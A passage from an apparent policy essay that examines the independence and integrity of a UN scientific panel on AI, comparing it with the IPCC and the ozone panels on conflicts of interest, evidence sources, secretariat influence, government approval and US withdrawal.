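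It is fair to criticize the wording, but Bengio's influence doesn't fully explain it. By Salvaggio's own account, the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed. The report's contents don't fit the broader complaint very well either. Of its eight headline findings, one is that AI is outpacing efforts to measure and govern it, and another concerns agents. Most of the rest are about who builds AI, who can use it and what it does to human rights. One is that AI can erode people's "shared reality", which the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, has campaigned about for years. Members' interests probably did shape the report, but in more than one direction.

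The IPCC would call this bias, not a conflict of interest. Under its policy, a conflict of interest exists only when someone could gain directly from a finding, and the IPCC deals with strong opinions by putting people who disagree on the same team. The line is not always clear. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and might raise money more easily if governments worried more about losing control of it. The IPCC asks about such positions on its form, though it notes in its policy that they are often harmless.

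Governments also limited the panel's agenda by excluding military AI from its remit and fixing when it reports. Within those limits, the panel picks its own topics. The Montreal Protocol's parties, by contrast, put questions to their panels, as they did about HFC-23 in Kigali. An AI treaty could give its parties the same right, provided the panel could also investigate subjects no government had raised. Otherwise the parties could keep an awkward subject out of the reports by never asking about it.

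### Whose evidence the panel uses

Companies can influence a panel without having anyone on it, because the panel depends on what they publish. Tucker and colleagues observe that the preliminary report criticises developers for assessing the safety of their own models, yet relies heavily on benchmark scores and other figures from developers or groups close to them. For example, according to *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, the report's box on dangerous cyber abilities takes its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model from two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in the same Anthropic project.

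A company's claim can be true even if the company benefits from it, and the panel had little else to cite for a model that few outsiders could use. But it could still have told readers which figures came from the developer and which others had reproduced. That would take a few words per claim and would not require anyone's cooperation.

Tucker and colleagues also think the panel played down its members' disagreements, although its mandate is to document them. They want it to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as a consensus and how it treats minority views. Britain's representative had made a similar request on the day the members were appointed, urging them to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public.

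### The secretariat

A panel's staff can influence it by drafting its text, and a government can influence the staff. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons organisation, and threatened to withhold its dues. It accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty as the United States prepared for war. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A year later an international tribunal found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

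The UN panel's difficulty comes from within the UN. Tony Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that UN agencies compete for donors and for mandates on AI, and that governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They did not want to give this job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution called for support from across the UN system. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. Nine of the 21 people named in the preliminary report as supporting the panel belong to the office, including everyone listed under coordination, fundraising and communications.

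The report describes one sensible safeguard, which is that the three people who helped with drafting work for the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content. It does not mention a similar arrangement for the nine rapporteurs, who came from bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union that run their own AI programmes. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeated, in the press release about the OpenAI incident, that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work". That release lists the digital office's staff as media contacts and made bolder claims than the panel's own summary of its brief. If the office wrote the release, it influenced what most people heard even though it had no say in the findings. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the two, and letting the panel's members approve its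 press releases would be an easy first step.

### Approval of the text

Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The panel has a strong answer to this criticism. Its preliminary report states that it had "full discretion" over the content, and the UN says the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The text also suggests that this is true, because it warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", a phrase that governments would have had trouble approving line by line.

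Morse and colleagues would have given governments a limited power to edit. Their council of 40 states could have added footnotes recording dissent, and could have changed the wording if two-thirds of them (27 states) agreed to each amendment, so one country could not have deleted a table on its own. Footnotes seem better than amendments, because a government has to object in public and the finding stays in the text.

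### The power to leave

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies "as soon as possible". The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC, the climate convention and the United Nations University, which employs the AI panel's drafting staff. The order only starts the process, and leaving the climate convention takes a year from formal notice.

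The IPCC has kept more of its American expertise than of its American funding. When the US government stopped nominating authors in 2025, an alliance of American universities nominated some instead, and the IPCC chose some of them. Letting organisations other than governments nominate experts can therefore help a panel keep experts from a country whose government stops taking part. The UN AI Panel has a similar protection because people applied to join it directly. Its two American members serve even though the US government voted against the whole list of proposed members.

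The US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted", called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel can't do either, because it has no power to make rules. The objection would be stronger against a treaty panel that advised on binding limits, and a US withdrawal would do far more damage to such a panel. The United States could stop its companies from giving the panel evidence, and they hold most of what it would need. No rule about experts can prevent that. The threat alone would give the United States, and to a lesser extent China, something close to the formal veto they would have under MIRI's draft treaty. Panel members who knew this might soften their advice without anyone asking them to.

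### When a panel is too far from governments

Negotiators agreed fairly easily that the UN panel should be independent of large technology companies, but they disagreed about its independence from governments. According to Oweke, the bloc of developing countries wanted states to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could guide its administration and governance, and a bigger part in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions had merit. Most developing countries have no frontier developers and few experts, so a link to the panel was one of the few ways they could get their questions answered. Rich countries had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summaries for years.

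They settled the matter with a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should adopt its rules. The IPCC's member governments wrote its conflict-of-interest policy and can tighten it. Nobody outside the UN panel has a clear mandate to do this, so keeping governments at a distance has left the panel's members to oversee their own conflicts of interest. The September press release repeats the assurances about the secretariat and UN approval but does not mention members' declarations or the size of donations.

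Distance from governments also makes findings easier to ignore, and the UN panel's warnings about loss of control seem to have been ignored in Geneva. The ozone panels avoided this without letting governments edit their summaries. The parties choose the experts, ask them questions and need the answers because they have to decide on limits. The UN panel's readers have no decision to make. A treaty would change that, and it could also require each party to reply in writing within a few months, saying which findings it accepts and why it rejects the others. A government would have to read the advice in order to reply, though it could still disregard it.

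Governments that cannot edit a panel's reports may still be able to end the panel. The UN panel's members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, about four months after the first full report. Members who want the panel to continue have a reason to avoid offending too many governments in that report. The Montreal Protocol's parties wrote regular assessments into the treaty, so a government that wanted to end them would have to get an amendment ratified.
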